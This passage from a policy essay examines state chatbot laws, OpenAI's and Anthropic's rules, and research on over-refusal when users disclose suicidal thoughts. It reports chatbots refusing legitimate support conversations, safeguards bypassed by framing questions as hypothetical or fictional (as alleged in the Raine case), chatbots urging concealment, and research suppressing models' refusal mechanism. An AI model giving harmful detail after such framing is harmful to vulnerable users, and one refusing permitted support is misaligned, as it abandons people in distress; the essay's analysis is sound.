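None of these laws clearly requires a chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide, but some are worded loosely enough that a cautious company could read them as requiring it.

### Detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people

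New York requires "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" any suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. The chatbot must also refer the person to a service such as the 988 crisis line. If our late-night writer's message counts as suicidal ideation, the chatbot could give the number and then either ask whether they are thinking about killing themselves or change the subject. The company could probably defend either reply. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what efforts are reasonable beyond the referral.

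New York's law counts a system as an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, keeps up a personal dialogue and asks emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. A company might try to avoid the law by training its chatbot not to ask such questions, even though clinicians recommend asking them. California's definition is harder to avoid because it depends on what a chatbot can do. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it probably covers ChatGPT, which many people also use as a confidant.

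The main duty in SB 243 is harder to interpret. A company must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". This could mean only content that promotes suicide or self-harm, or it could mean anything on the subject, including a clinician's question about whether someone is safe. The law gives only one example of what the protocol must include, a notice referring the user to a crisis service, which a company can display without stopping the conversation.

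The reporting rules make the broad reading more plausible. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Taken literally, this wording means companies must describe a blanket restriction that the law does not expressly require.

An earlier draft was closer to New York's law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, it required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. The final wording instead concerns what the chatbot produces. Legislators may have wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, which the draft didn't mention, but they could have written that directly. The narrow reading makes more sense of the law as a whole, because a chatbot that could produce nothing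 about suicide could hardly explain why it was referring someone. That reading would allow supportive conversation alongside the referral.

Neither state requires the company to warn anyone else, as clinicians must sometimes do under their duty to protect. SB 243's limits on sexual content are also narrow. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to have sex. The law still allows the chatbot to answer a teenager who asks whether what happened at a party was rape.

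### Banning AI therapy

Illinois prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" could cover much ordinary support, but the law exempts self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would probably rely on that exemption. It's unclear whether a long, personal conversation about someone's wish to die still counts as self-help material.

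The Illinois General Assembly was stricter with therapists. They may use AI for scheduling and, under certain conditions, for notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states." The father with OCD could use ChatGPT at home to practise tolerating uncertainty, but his therapist could not give him a chatbot designed and supervised for that purpose. A clinic that used AI to detect when a client seemed suicidal might also break the law, even though New York requires companion chatbots to do much the same.

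Nevada's ban depends more on what the company claims and intends. A provider may not state or imply that its AI can give professional mental health care, or offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. A general chatbot that responds kindly to a disclosure seems to be allowed. If its developer trained it to assess suicide risk and write safety plans as a clinician would, it would be more useful to our late-night writer but also easier to describe as specifically programmed for care. A nervous developer might therefore leave that training out.

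MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences* reports the psychiatrist John Torous's view that such laws are largely futile and impossible to enforce, because chatbots' terms and conditions already deny that they provide therapy. He is probably right about most general chatbots, but a disclaimer may not protect every product. Illinois bans providing therapy as well as advertising it, and Nevada's second rule concerns how a company programs its system. The bans should at least deter companies from selling an "AI therapist".

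The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* makes the opposite complaint, that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. Together, these criticisms suggest that the bans most restrict products that clinicians might design and supervise, while people continue to confide in general chatbots that don't claim to provide therapy.

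### Utah's conditions

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, again after a week away, and whenever the person asks. The company may not sell what users write or use it to choose which advertisements they see, except advertisements for the chatbot itself.

A company in Utah can choose to file a detailed safety policy with the state. If it follows the policy, it has a defence against a state accusation of practising therapy without a licence. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* describes this as a deal between the state and the company. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company follows clinical best practice, and how the chatbot responds in real time when someone is at acute risk of physical harm. The policy must also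 put users' safety ahead of profit and time spent on the product.

None of these conditions requires a chatbot to refuse. Clinical best practice includes asking about suicide, so a chatbot that declined to discuss it would be hard to defend under such a policy. Utah also expects companies to test that their chatbot poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed therapist. That standard is sensible, but proving that a chatbot meets it would be very hard because a trial comparing suicide attempts would have to be very large. The state could end up accepting much weaker evidence. Because the law covers only chatbots that people would reasonably expect to help with their mental health, its effect on general chatbots is uncertain.

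### Oregon drops an order to interrupt

By June 2026, eleven states had passed laws on consumer chatbots (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). Oregon's law is the most useful for therapeutic conversation, largely because legislators changed it.

The first draft of a bill before the Oregon Legislative Assembly would have come close to a blanket restriction, requiring a chatbot to "immediately interrupt" any conversation that consisted of a user's suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent. The bill was later changed. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported that its sponsor had been in touch with Lines for Life, an Oregon suicide prevention organisation, but not whether this led to the change.

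Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), as passed in March, requires a chatbot to give a user who expresses suicidal thoughts contact details for 988, or for a youth support line if the company identifies them as under 25. It does not require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation. The company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide in advance how the chatbot will intervene further if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts. Legislators also narrowed the draft's ban on content from anything that "could cause" suicidal thoughts, which might have included a sad story, to content that encourages them.

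Oregon's law therefore requires a company to plan for people who keep talking after a referral. It doesn't specify the further intervention, which could be a question about safety, help with making a call, or a second, longer list of phone numbers.

Washington also narrowed its wording. The original bill would have banned content "encouraging or describing self-harm", which could include a woman's account of her own recovery. The version the House passed, the Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), bans content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm", which changes something close to a ban on the subject into a ban on instructions. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures against chatbots that encourage minors to keep things from their parents, which is part of what the Raines allege ChatGPT did. Oregon's and Washington's laws both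 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

### Other new rules

Several states have focused on children. In September 2026 California's governor signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Shorter sessions could help with safeguards that weaken over a long conversation, as long as the limit doesn't cut someone off during a crisis. New York followed in October with a law, also in force from January 2027, against 12 kinds of unsafe chatbot feature for minors, including encouraging self-harm and holding lewd conversations (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A chatbot that can't encourage self-harm can still support a teenager who brings it up,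 but a company might struggle to decide whether a teenager's frank question about sex makes a conversation lewd.

Tennessee has taken a narrower approach to AI therapy. Since July 2026, it has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). This prohibition does not restrict what a chatbot may discuss. A US House committee has approved a bill on chatbots and adolescents that would set a federal standard, including mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

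Outside the United States, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules in December 2025. Under the draft, a human would have to take over the conversation when a user explicitly talked of carrying out suicide or self-harm, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, but has no specific rule on how a chatbot should respond to suicidal thoughts.

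### When a chatbot is a medical device

Medical device regulators start from what a product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating an illness, and generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would need the FDA's authorisation, but one sold for managing everyday stress might not, even if a user had the same conversation about suicide with both. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, similarly considers a product's purpose, and how much the software does, in its 2025 guidance on digital mental health products.

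In November 2025 the FDA asked its outside advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would treat adults with major depression. At that point the agency had not authorised any generative AI product for mental health. The meeting covered the benefits and risks of such products and the evidence and monitoring they would need, but it produced no list of forbidden subjects. Many people with depression have suicidal thoughts, so a company seeking authorisation would need to show that its chatbot responded to them safely, and refusing to discuss them would be a poor way to do that. The developer of a general chatbot has the opposite incentive, to disclaim treatment and avoid anything that resembles it.

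### Does liability produce standard replies?

Tang and colleagues warn that regulation may lead companies to prefer standard replies that are easy to defend in court over replies that fit the person's situation. They give SB 243 as an example, because the referrals it requires resemble the generic ones that some of their participants found dismissive or unsafe. They raise this as a research question and haven't measured the effect, but it is plausible.

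A company can prove from its records that it displayed a crisis number, but it would have more trouble proving that its chatbot asked a good question, and anything else the chatbot says could be quoted in a lawsuit. California will collect the number of referrals each company makes but not how many people used them, so a company that improved its chatbot's conversations would have nothing extra to report. The right to sue adds to the pressure. *Oregon SB 1546*, a note to businesses from the law firm Baker Botts, describes the change as a move from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay".

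Lawyers' summaries can also make a law sound stricter than it is. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* tells businesses that Washington prohibits companion chatbots from discussing "certain emotionally triggering topics", such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The text the House passed bans encouragement and instructions and requires referrals, but it doesn't ban discussion of these topics. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes a ban on content that "encourages or describes self-harm", leaving out the text's words "how to commit". A company that relied on either summary could adopt a blanket restriction that the legislature had decided against.

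Supporters of these laws can reply that companies did badly without them. Most of the chatbots that Scholich and colleagues tried in 2024 gave no specific emergency number. A briefing by Washington's state technology agency (WaTech, 2025) cites tests by Common Sense Media in which chatbots encouraged suicidal behaviour in teenage users. In a study that MedCity News describes, Annika Marie Schoene of Northeastern University tested six models. All of them at first refused to give advice on suicide and self-harm, but she found their safeguards easy to get around by insisting that her questions were hypothetical.

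This is a good argument for a legal minimum, but Schoene's test shows why a referral isn't enough. In the conversation MedCity News quotes, ChatGPT first advised contacting a professional or someone trusted, then gave dangerous detail. A crisis number in the first reply would have met New York's referral duty without preventing what followed. Oregon's and Washington's bans on harmful content address this failure more directly.

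The effect of liability depends on what the law requires companies to do. If a referral is enough, companies have little legal reason to do more. Oregon's requirement for a further, clinically informed response gives them a reason to hire clinicians, although the phrase "best practices" is vague enough to make some companies cautious. Legislators could reduce that caution by stating that a chatbot may keep talking with someone after referring them, and by offering companies a defence like Utah's if they follow a published clinical protocol. They could also ask companies to report how many people said they had used a crisis service, as the Koko researchers did.

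## Policies that depend on context

Most of the new state laws require a chatbot to refer people in distress to a crisis service and leave the rest of the conversation to the developer. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their own models therefore matter more to our late-night writer than any statute. Both companies mostly use policies that depend on context. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues explain that fixed rules are more predictable than judgement, make violations easier to spot and make the model harder to manipulate, but can go badly wrong in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic favours fixed rules where mistakes are very costly, where the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people would exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

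A request for a suicide method meets all three conditions, so a fixed rule makes sense there. Mistakes also do serious harm in a conversation about suicidal thoughts, but refusing to have the conversation may be a mistake of that kind.

Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model learns from a rigid rule. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This hypothesis is based on Anthropic's view that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model.

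"Context" can mean what someone asks for, how much danger they seem to be in, which product they are using, who they claim to be, or how old they are. A chatbot can misread any of these, and who is harmed depends on which one it misreads.

### What the person asks for

A chatbot using safe completion judges a possible answer mainly by its content. If our writer's next message asked for a method of suicide, the chatbot would say plainly that it won't give one, then ask whether the writer is in danger now. A novelist who asked the same question wouldn't get a method either, but could keep discussing the character's state of mind.

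OpenAI made safe completion the standard style of refusal in its Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) applies it to other subjects too. If a user asks for an explicit story about two people on a train, the model should say that it can't write explicit material and offer a steamy but non-graphic version. If a user who hates their body asks for help starving themselves unnoticed, the model should acknowledge the feeling, decline to help with the plan and suggest talking about alternatives. OpenAI revised the Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. It describes those revisions as mainly about teenagers and topics such as false premises, and lists no change to the adult rules on self-harm.

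Safe completion works less well when the dangerous part of an answer is hard to separate from the rest. A person could ask a dozen small factual questions over an evening, none of which alone amounts to a method. A model that judged each reply separately might answer them all. The model has to assess its answers together, which is difficult in long conversations, where safeguards tend to weaken. A safe completion can also become a soft refusal if the chatbot leaves something out without saying so.

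If the chatbot mistakes a harmless detail for a dangerous one, the user loses part of an answer but can continue the conversation. The opposite mistake harms the person in danger. The first error is mild enough that a developer can reasonably withhold details about methods whenever there is doubt.

### How much danger the conversation shows

Some harmless requests become worrying because of what the person said just before. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should express concern about the user's safety and suggest a crisis line. A list of shops would break those rules, although it would be the right answer if the user had mentioned only a weekend project.

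OpenAI's rule also covers hints of suicidal intent. One of its examples is "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good", which is very close to what our late-night writer typed. The model should respond to a hint as it would to an open statement of intent whenever the context strongly suggests a credible risk.

A graded response changes with the apparent danger, much as a clinician's questions do. OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, the model should acknowledge the experience and gently ask about times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. If the user says the experience is stressful and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, the model should decline to give reasons, suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and explain how to get urgent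 help. OpenAI treats agreeing with the belief as a violation in both cases, and treats the gentle questioning as a minor fault in the second.

The recommended reply to the calm user in this example doesn't suggest seeing anyone, though a calm person with a fixed false belief may need a doctor just as much as a frightened one. A policy that depends on apparent danger gives the least help to people who hide their distress or don't recognise it. Common Sense Media found a similar problem when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford psychiatrists. *Major AI Chatbots Unsafe for Teen Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers.

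A chatbot can reduce this kind of error by asking a clarifying question. OpenAI bars its models from asking what users intend in order to decide whether to comply, which prevents interrogations that people could pass by lying. But the chatbot would use our writer's answer to "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" to decide what to ask next, and it would withhold methods whatever the writer said. In its guidance on mental health, OpenAI already instructs the model to help people "explore what they are experiencing", and it could also instruct the model to ask about safety.

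Another way to respond to apparent danger is to switch the conversation to a more careful model. OpenAI began switching to the faster GPT-5 Instant in these cases after retraining it and finding that it handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. Switching helps only if the system detects the distress, so people who only hint at their distress may stay with a weaker model. The system wouldn't need to detect distress first if every model met the same standard.

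### Which product the person is using

Claude's constitution allows the right answer to depend on the product in which a deployer uses Claude. One of its examples is a question about the maximum dose of a medicine. Most people who ask have an ordinary reason, such as a fever or a sick child, but a few may be planning to hurt themselves. Claude can get some idea of who is likely to be asking from the product.

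| Product | Who is probably asking | A suitable reply | Who bears the error if that guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference tool for hospital staff | A nurse or doctor treating a patient | Give the limit and the clinical detail needed to treat the patient | A suicidal member of staff, who gets the detail without being asked how they are |
| A general assistant | Almost anyone | Give the dose on the label, and say whom to call if someone has taken more | A nurse who needed more detail, or a person in danger whom the label's advice doesn't reach |
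| An airline's booking assistant | A traveller who has wandered off the subject | Say that it can't advise on medicines, and suggest a pharmacist or, if someone has taken too much, emergency help | A parent in a hurry, who has to look elsewhere |

Signs of danger should outweigh all of this. If the person had just written that everyone would be better off without them, even the hospital tool should stop treating the message as a routine question and ask about the remark.

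Deployers can change some of OpenAI's rules but not others. They can't switch off the ban on enabling self-harm, and the same section requires the model to direct anyone in imminent danger to immediate help. The rule on erotica ranks one level lower, but only OpenAI can loosen it. A sex therapist's app therefore couldn't turn on explicit stories, although the exceptions for medical and scientific contexts would let it answer frank questions about intercourse. Deployers can override the instruction never to change the subject or end the conversation when a user discusses mental health. Under the written policy, a shop can therefore keep its chatbot from discussing our writer's marriage, but the chatbot should still point to help if the writer seems to be at risk.

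Anthropic's rules also set minimum requirements that deployers can't remove. Claude should give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, and it should tell people when it can't help with something so that they can look elsewhere.

OpenAI has a similar rule that when a deployer's instructions significantly change a reply, the model must not apply them in a way that misleads the user, unless the deployer has marked them as confidential. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a distance in miles from a model that may use only metric units. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. For our writer, the rule would favour "I can't talk about this here, but these people can" over an unexplained suggestion about sleep. The exception for confidential instructions weakens the rule, because a deployer that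 wants to hide a restriction can mark it as confidential.

A product's label is also weak evidence of its quality. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes a test of five AI therapy apps, again with Stanford psychiatrists. The researchers conducted more than 3,100 exchanges covering 13 conditions and rated one of the most popular apps an unacceptable risk. If a deployer says its chatbot is for therapy, a model can infer that the users are more likely to be vulnerable, but not that a clinician is supervising. A developer should ask for evidence of supervision before loosening a rule for such an app, because the people who trusted the label will suffer if there is none.

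### Who the person claims to be

Anyone can type "I'm a nurse" or "this is for a novel", and a general chatbot usually can't check. Such a claim is useful evidence only if people with a genuine reason make it more often than people without one. Once users learn that the claim gets them an answer, people without a genuine reason start making it too, and it loses most of its value. Adam Raine allegedly got an answer about suicide methods by saying that he was building a character.

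A chatbot should not give out dangerous details just because a user claims to have a particular job. Wrongly doubting a user does less harm when they can get the information elsewhere. A nurse whom the chatbot refuses can look up the dose in a hospital reference or ask a pharmacist, but a suicidal person who lied to get the information may die if the chatbot answers.

Other people have more to lose when a chatbot doubts them. The father with OCD can't prove that a therapist set his writing exercise, and no reference book will help him with it. But a chatbot can help him without describing how to hurt a child, and that help would be reasonable even if he had no therapist. When a chatbot can't verify a claim, the best answer is generally one that would be safe if the claim were false.

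A chatbot usually risks little by believing a claim that calls for more caution, unlike one that calls for less. OpenAI tells its models to refuse help when a user states an illegal purpose, even if the models would give someone else the same information. Similarly, ChatGPT accepts a user's statement that they are 15, but a user the system takes for a minor may have to prove that they are an adult.

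When a user's identity matters, the deployer can check it better than the model can. A hospital can limit its tool to staff who log in with their work accounts. The model can then rely on the hospital's check, and the hospital becomes responsible if it gives accounts to the wrong people.

### Age and ChatGPT for Teens

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, after showing a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: the model should put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals; encourage support from people offline; treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults; and be open about what they can expect.

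The model takes extra care with subjects like suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and sexual roleplay. It refuses to take part in immersive roleplay about self-harm, sex or violence, or to help a teenager conceal harm. When there is a credible risk, it encourages the teenager to involve a parent, guardian, professional or other trusted adult. The rule on concealment addresses one of the worst allegations in the Raines' complaint, that ChatGPT urged their son to keep a sign of his plans hidden. Including other trusted adults is also important because a teenager whose stepfather hits her may need to tell a teacher.

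OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users enter it automatically, without a separate app, if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive notifications in a limited number of high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds that the teenager must agree to the link.

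The headline of Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press report, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, described a chatbot that "doesn't talk about sex or suicide". OpenAI's principles contain no such blanket restriction. They call for extra care "when discussing" these subjects, which implies that the chatbot will discuss them. A teenager who reads only the headline may never ask the chatbot whether what happened at a party was rape.

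For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed or had got worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and the parent accounts received no alert. Accounts with a longer history might behave differently, but a parent who has just linked accounts would expect alerts to work from the first day.

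*Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), drawing on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that ChatGPT's replies in a crisis failed three of the five tests for severe harm that Common Sense Media calls "Red Lines". The testers also objected that the chatbot kept inviting teenagers to stay in the chat during a crisis, although it had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to keep people talking. OpenAI disputes the findings and says the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work.

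The complaint about invitations to keep talking applies to some invitations more than others. A chatbot that writes "I'm here whenever you want to talk" to a suicidal 14-year-old may be encouraging her to rely on it, but one that writes "Stay with me while you call your aunt" is doing what a good helper would do. Because both messages ask her to stay, a fair test would look at whether the chatbot used the extra time to find out if she was safe and to bring in another person.

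In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that the new version doesn't act very differently from the old one, and that parents won't be able to tell. Unreliable alerts could be worse than none if parents take silence to mean that their child is well. Many families won't have alerts at all, because teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen version but no parental notifications, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) notes. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, written before the tests, supported separate versions for minors in principle but warned that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls.

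OpenAI gives people the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident of their age, so many of its errors will be adults treated as minors. A 40-year-old survivor of abuse might have to verify her age to get the adult version. That is a small burden if the teen version would discuss the abuse with her anyway, but a large one if it would refuse. If ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager gets adult replies and no parent is alerted. A teen version that talked frankly about distress but withheld methods of self-harm and sexual roleplay would reduce the harm of both errors, because guessing someone's age correctly would matter less.

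### Banners, alerts and closed conversations

Anthropic uses a classifier separate from Claude to decide when to show a banner referring users to crisis support. A false alarm only adds the banner and leaves Claude's reply unchanged, and the classifier can still trigger a referral if Claude omits one 200 messages into a chat. Both may miss the risk when someone only hints at suicide.

A banner is only a referral, and many people don't call. Showing it separately from Claude's reply could make things worse if Claude assumed the referral needed no follow-up. If Anthropic's software notified Claude when a banner appeared, Claude could ask, "There's a number on your screen. Is anything putting you off calling it?" The Koko trial suggests that a short exchange like this persuades some people to use a service.

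A chatbot should need more evidence to alert someone than to show a banner. Let *p* be the probability that a person is in danger, *b* the good an action does if they are, and *h* the harm it does if they aren't. The action is worth taking when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*. If *b* is positive, *p* must be greater than *h* ÷ (*h* + *b*). The values in the table are invented.

| Action | Harm if the person is safe (*h*) | Good if the person is in danger (*b*) | Probability needed |
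|---|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis banner | 1 | 49 | More than 2% |
| Alert a parent or chosen contact | 50 | 200 | More than 20% |
| End the conversation | 20 | Less than 0 | No probability is high enough |

The last row assumes that ending the conversation harms people in danger as well as people who are safe. Nobody has measured this, but if the assumption is right, a better classifier wouldn't help, because ending the conversation would be the wrong response even when the classifier correctly identified someone in danger.

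The illustrative detector described earlier with OpenAI's user figures was right about one flag in 23, or 4.3%, which would justify a banner in this example but not an alert. To raise that share to 20% while keeping all 450 correct flags, reviewers would have to dismiss at least 8,195 of the 9,995 false ones, about 82%. This is a good reason for trained people to check each case before OpenAI's Trusted Contact sends an alert. However, reviewers would read more than 10,000 private messages, most of them from people who were in no danger.

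A mistaken alert frightens the contact, and the user may stop confiding in the chatbot. The alert contains no transcript, so the contact can't easily judge how serious the situation is. An adult can choose a contact who is likely to help, but a teenager's alert goes to the linked parent, who may be the person she is afraid of. If she refuses the link, nobody receives an alert if she is suicidal. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting teenagers name a second trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

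When a chatbot wrongly ends a conversation, the user bears almost all of the harm. OpenAI instructs ChatGPT never to quit a mental health conversation, but it also plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone seems to fixate on violence. These policies conflict, and both could apply to the father with OCD. His fear is a mental health problem and he has no wish to hurt anyone, so the instruction to stay should take priority.

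### A common standard

Each developer currently settles these questions for itself, so one chatbot may show our late-night writer a banner, another may switch to a different model and a third may end the conversation. The Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies, charities and universities, has proposed that developers work towards shared guidance. Saltz and Leibowicz's 2026 primer for the Partnership gives them a common starting point. It explains how clinicians assess and respond to suicide risk, compares this with what chatbots do, and points to gaps such as the lack of a handover to a human.

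Shared guidance could start with a common definition of refusal, so people could compare companies' refusal rates. It could also say what a chatbot should ask after a disclosure, and how sure a company should be before it alerts someone. Smaller deployers would benefit most, because few of them can afford a panel of psychiatrists. OpenAI already publishes teen safety policies that other developers can build into their products, but guidance agreed among competitors and clinicians would depend less on one company's interests.

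A common standard would also spread any mistakes in it. If the guidance recommended a poor question or set the threshold for alerts too high, users of every chatbot that followed it would suffer, and there would be fewer other approaches to compare it with. Companies should therefore test the recommendations against one another before they all adopt them. The guidance would be voluntary, but it could acquire some legal force, because a court deciding what Oregon's law means by "clinical best practices" might well look to a standard the companies had already agreed on.

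## Refusing less and responding well are different things

When a company compares two policies for conversations about suicide, refusals are the easiest thing to measure. A chatbot's refusal rate is the share of messages it declines to engage with, whether openly or by deflecting. Response quality is harder to measure because it depends on whether the chatbot notices danger, gets its facts right, avoids agreeing with harmful beliefs and helps the person reach someone.

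Suppose a chatbot answers our late-night writer, "Lots of people feel like a burden when money is tight. Here are five ways to be more useful at home." The reply responds to what the writer said, so it isn't a refusal. But it accepts that the writer is a burden and never asks about suicide, so giving only a crisis line number might have been safer.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, measured refusals and quality separately in eight models. One test used 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts look for support. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, refused 0.7% of the posts, and Gemini-3.8-Flash refused 0.4%. But 63.9% of MedGemma's replies had at least one fault, compared with 17.8% of Gemini's. A developer who looked only at refusals would miss this difference in quality.

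### A risk label and a clinician's protocol

Goel and colleagues also tested whether replies improved when models were given a label describing the risk in the post or a protocol, written with clinicians, for how to respond. Each model answered every post four times: with neither addition, with the label alone, with the protocol alone, and with both.

The labels for the Reddit posts listed themes that a classifier had detected, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. Two more sets, one of 1,500 social media posts and one of 243 posts from X, had a simpler label indicating that human annotators had marked the post as self-harm.

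The protocol has three levels. For a person in crisis, the model should say that it is worried, validate the distress, give emergency and crisis numbers, encourage the person to contact someone they trust, and end by asking whether they are safe right now. At the middle level, it should ask directly about suicidal thoughts. At the lowest, it should respond with empathy and bring up suicide only if the post calls for it.

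AI judges scored the replies. One, running on the small model GPT-5-nano, decided whether each reply was a refusal, counting soft refusals such as generic sympathy. Another, running on the same model, checked each reply for 29 faults, including overlooking signs of danger, giving inaccurate information, agreeing with harmful beliefs and sounding too certain. The table gives the results for five of the models on the Reddit posts.

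| Model | Refused, no additions | Refused, label | Refused, protocol | Faulty, no additions | Faulty, label | Faulty, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 18.6% | 10.7% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
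| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

The label nearly eliminated Llama's refusals, but the share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. A developer who tracked only refusals would have called the label a success. On the Reddit posts, the label significantly increased faulty replies in four of the eight models and reduced them in none.

On the other two sets, the label helped some models and harmed others. The worst result was Gemma-3-27B's on the posts from X. With the label, it overlooked distress less often, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across the models, such errors included irrelevant or unreliable sources of help and unnecessary advice to escalate. The label marked a post as serious but gave no guidance on how to respond, and Gemma seems to have responded badly without it.

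The protocol alone significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). The two exceptions were on posts from X, where Gemini-3.8-Flash barely changed and gpt-oss-20b improved by too little to rule out chance. With the protocol alone, each model had to choose the level of concern itself, and some may have set it too low for a brief post. When the researchers also supplied the label, which fixed the level, faulty replies fell in all 24 comparisons.

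These results matter for products that use a classifier to detect distress. For example, if Anthropic told Claude whenever its crisis banner appeared, the alert alone might make Claude's replies worse, so the company would need to send instructions with it.

The protocol's success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because its instructions overlap with the marking scheme. One of the 29 faults is failing to respond to signs of suicide risk, and the protocol requires the model to respond to them. The crisis instructions also limit the reply to about 150 words and forbid general advice and coping exercises, so the model has less opportunity to give inaccurate advice about treatment.

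Even so, the crisis instructions describe a sensible first reply, but Goel and colleagues tested only first replies. If our writer answered "I'm safe, I just want to talk" and the chatbot followed the same instructions again, it would repeat the numbers and still decline to discuss the problem. By the fifth message, its replies would resemble the repetitive referrals that users complained about in interviews.

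### What happened when researchers suppressed refusal

Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the refusals. Using examples that had nothing to do with suicide, they identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The same pattern predicted which disclosures of suicidal thoughts Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse. When they compared a disclosure the model had openly refused with one it had answered, the pattern was stronger for the refused one 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the set of posts, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most of the other models refused too few disclosures for a similar check.

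When the researchers suppressed the pattern, refusals fell, so the pattern must contribute to them. A mechanism that helps a model refuse dangerous requests can therefore also make it turn away someone who says they want to die. This doesn't prove that the model mistakes the disclosure for a dangerous request.

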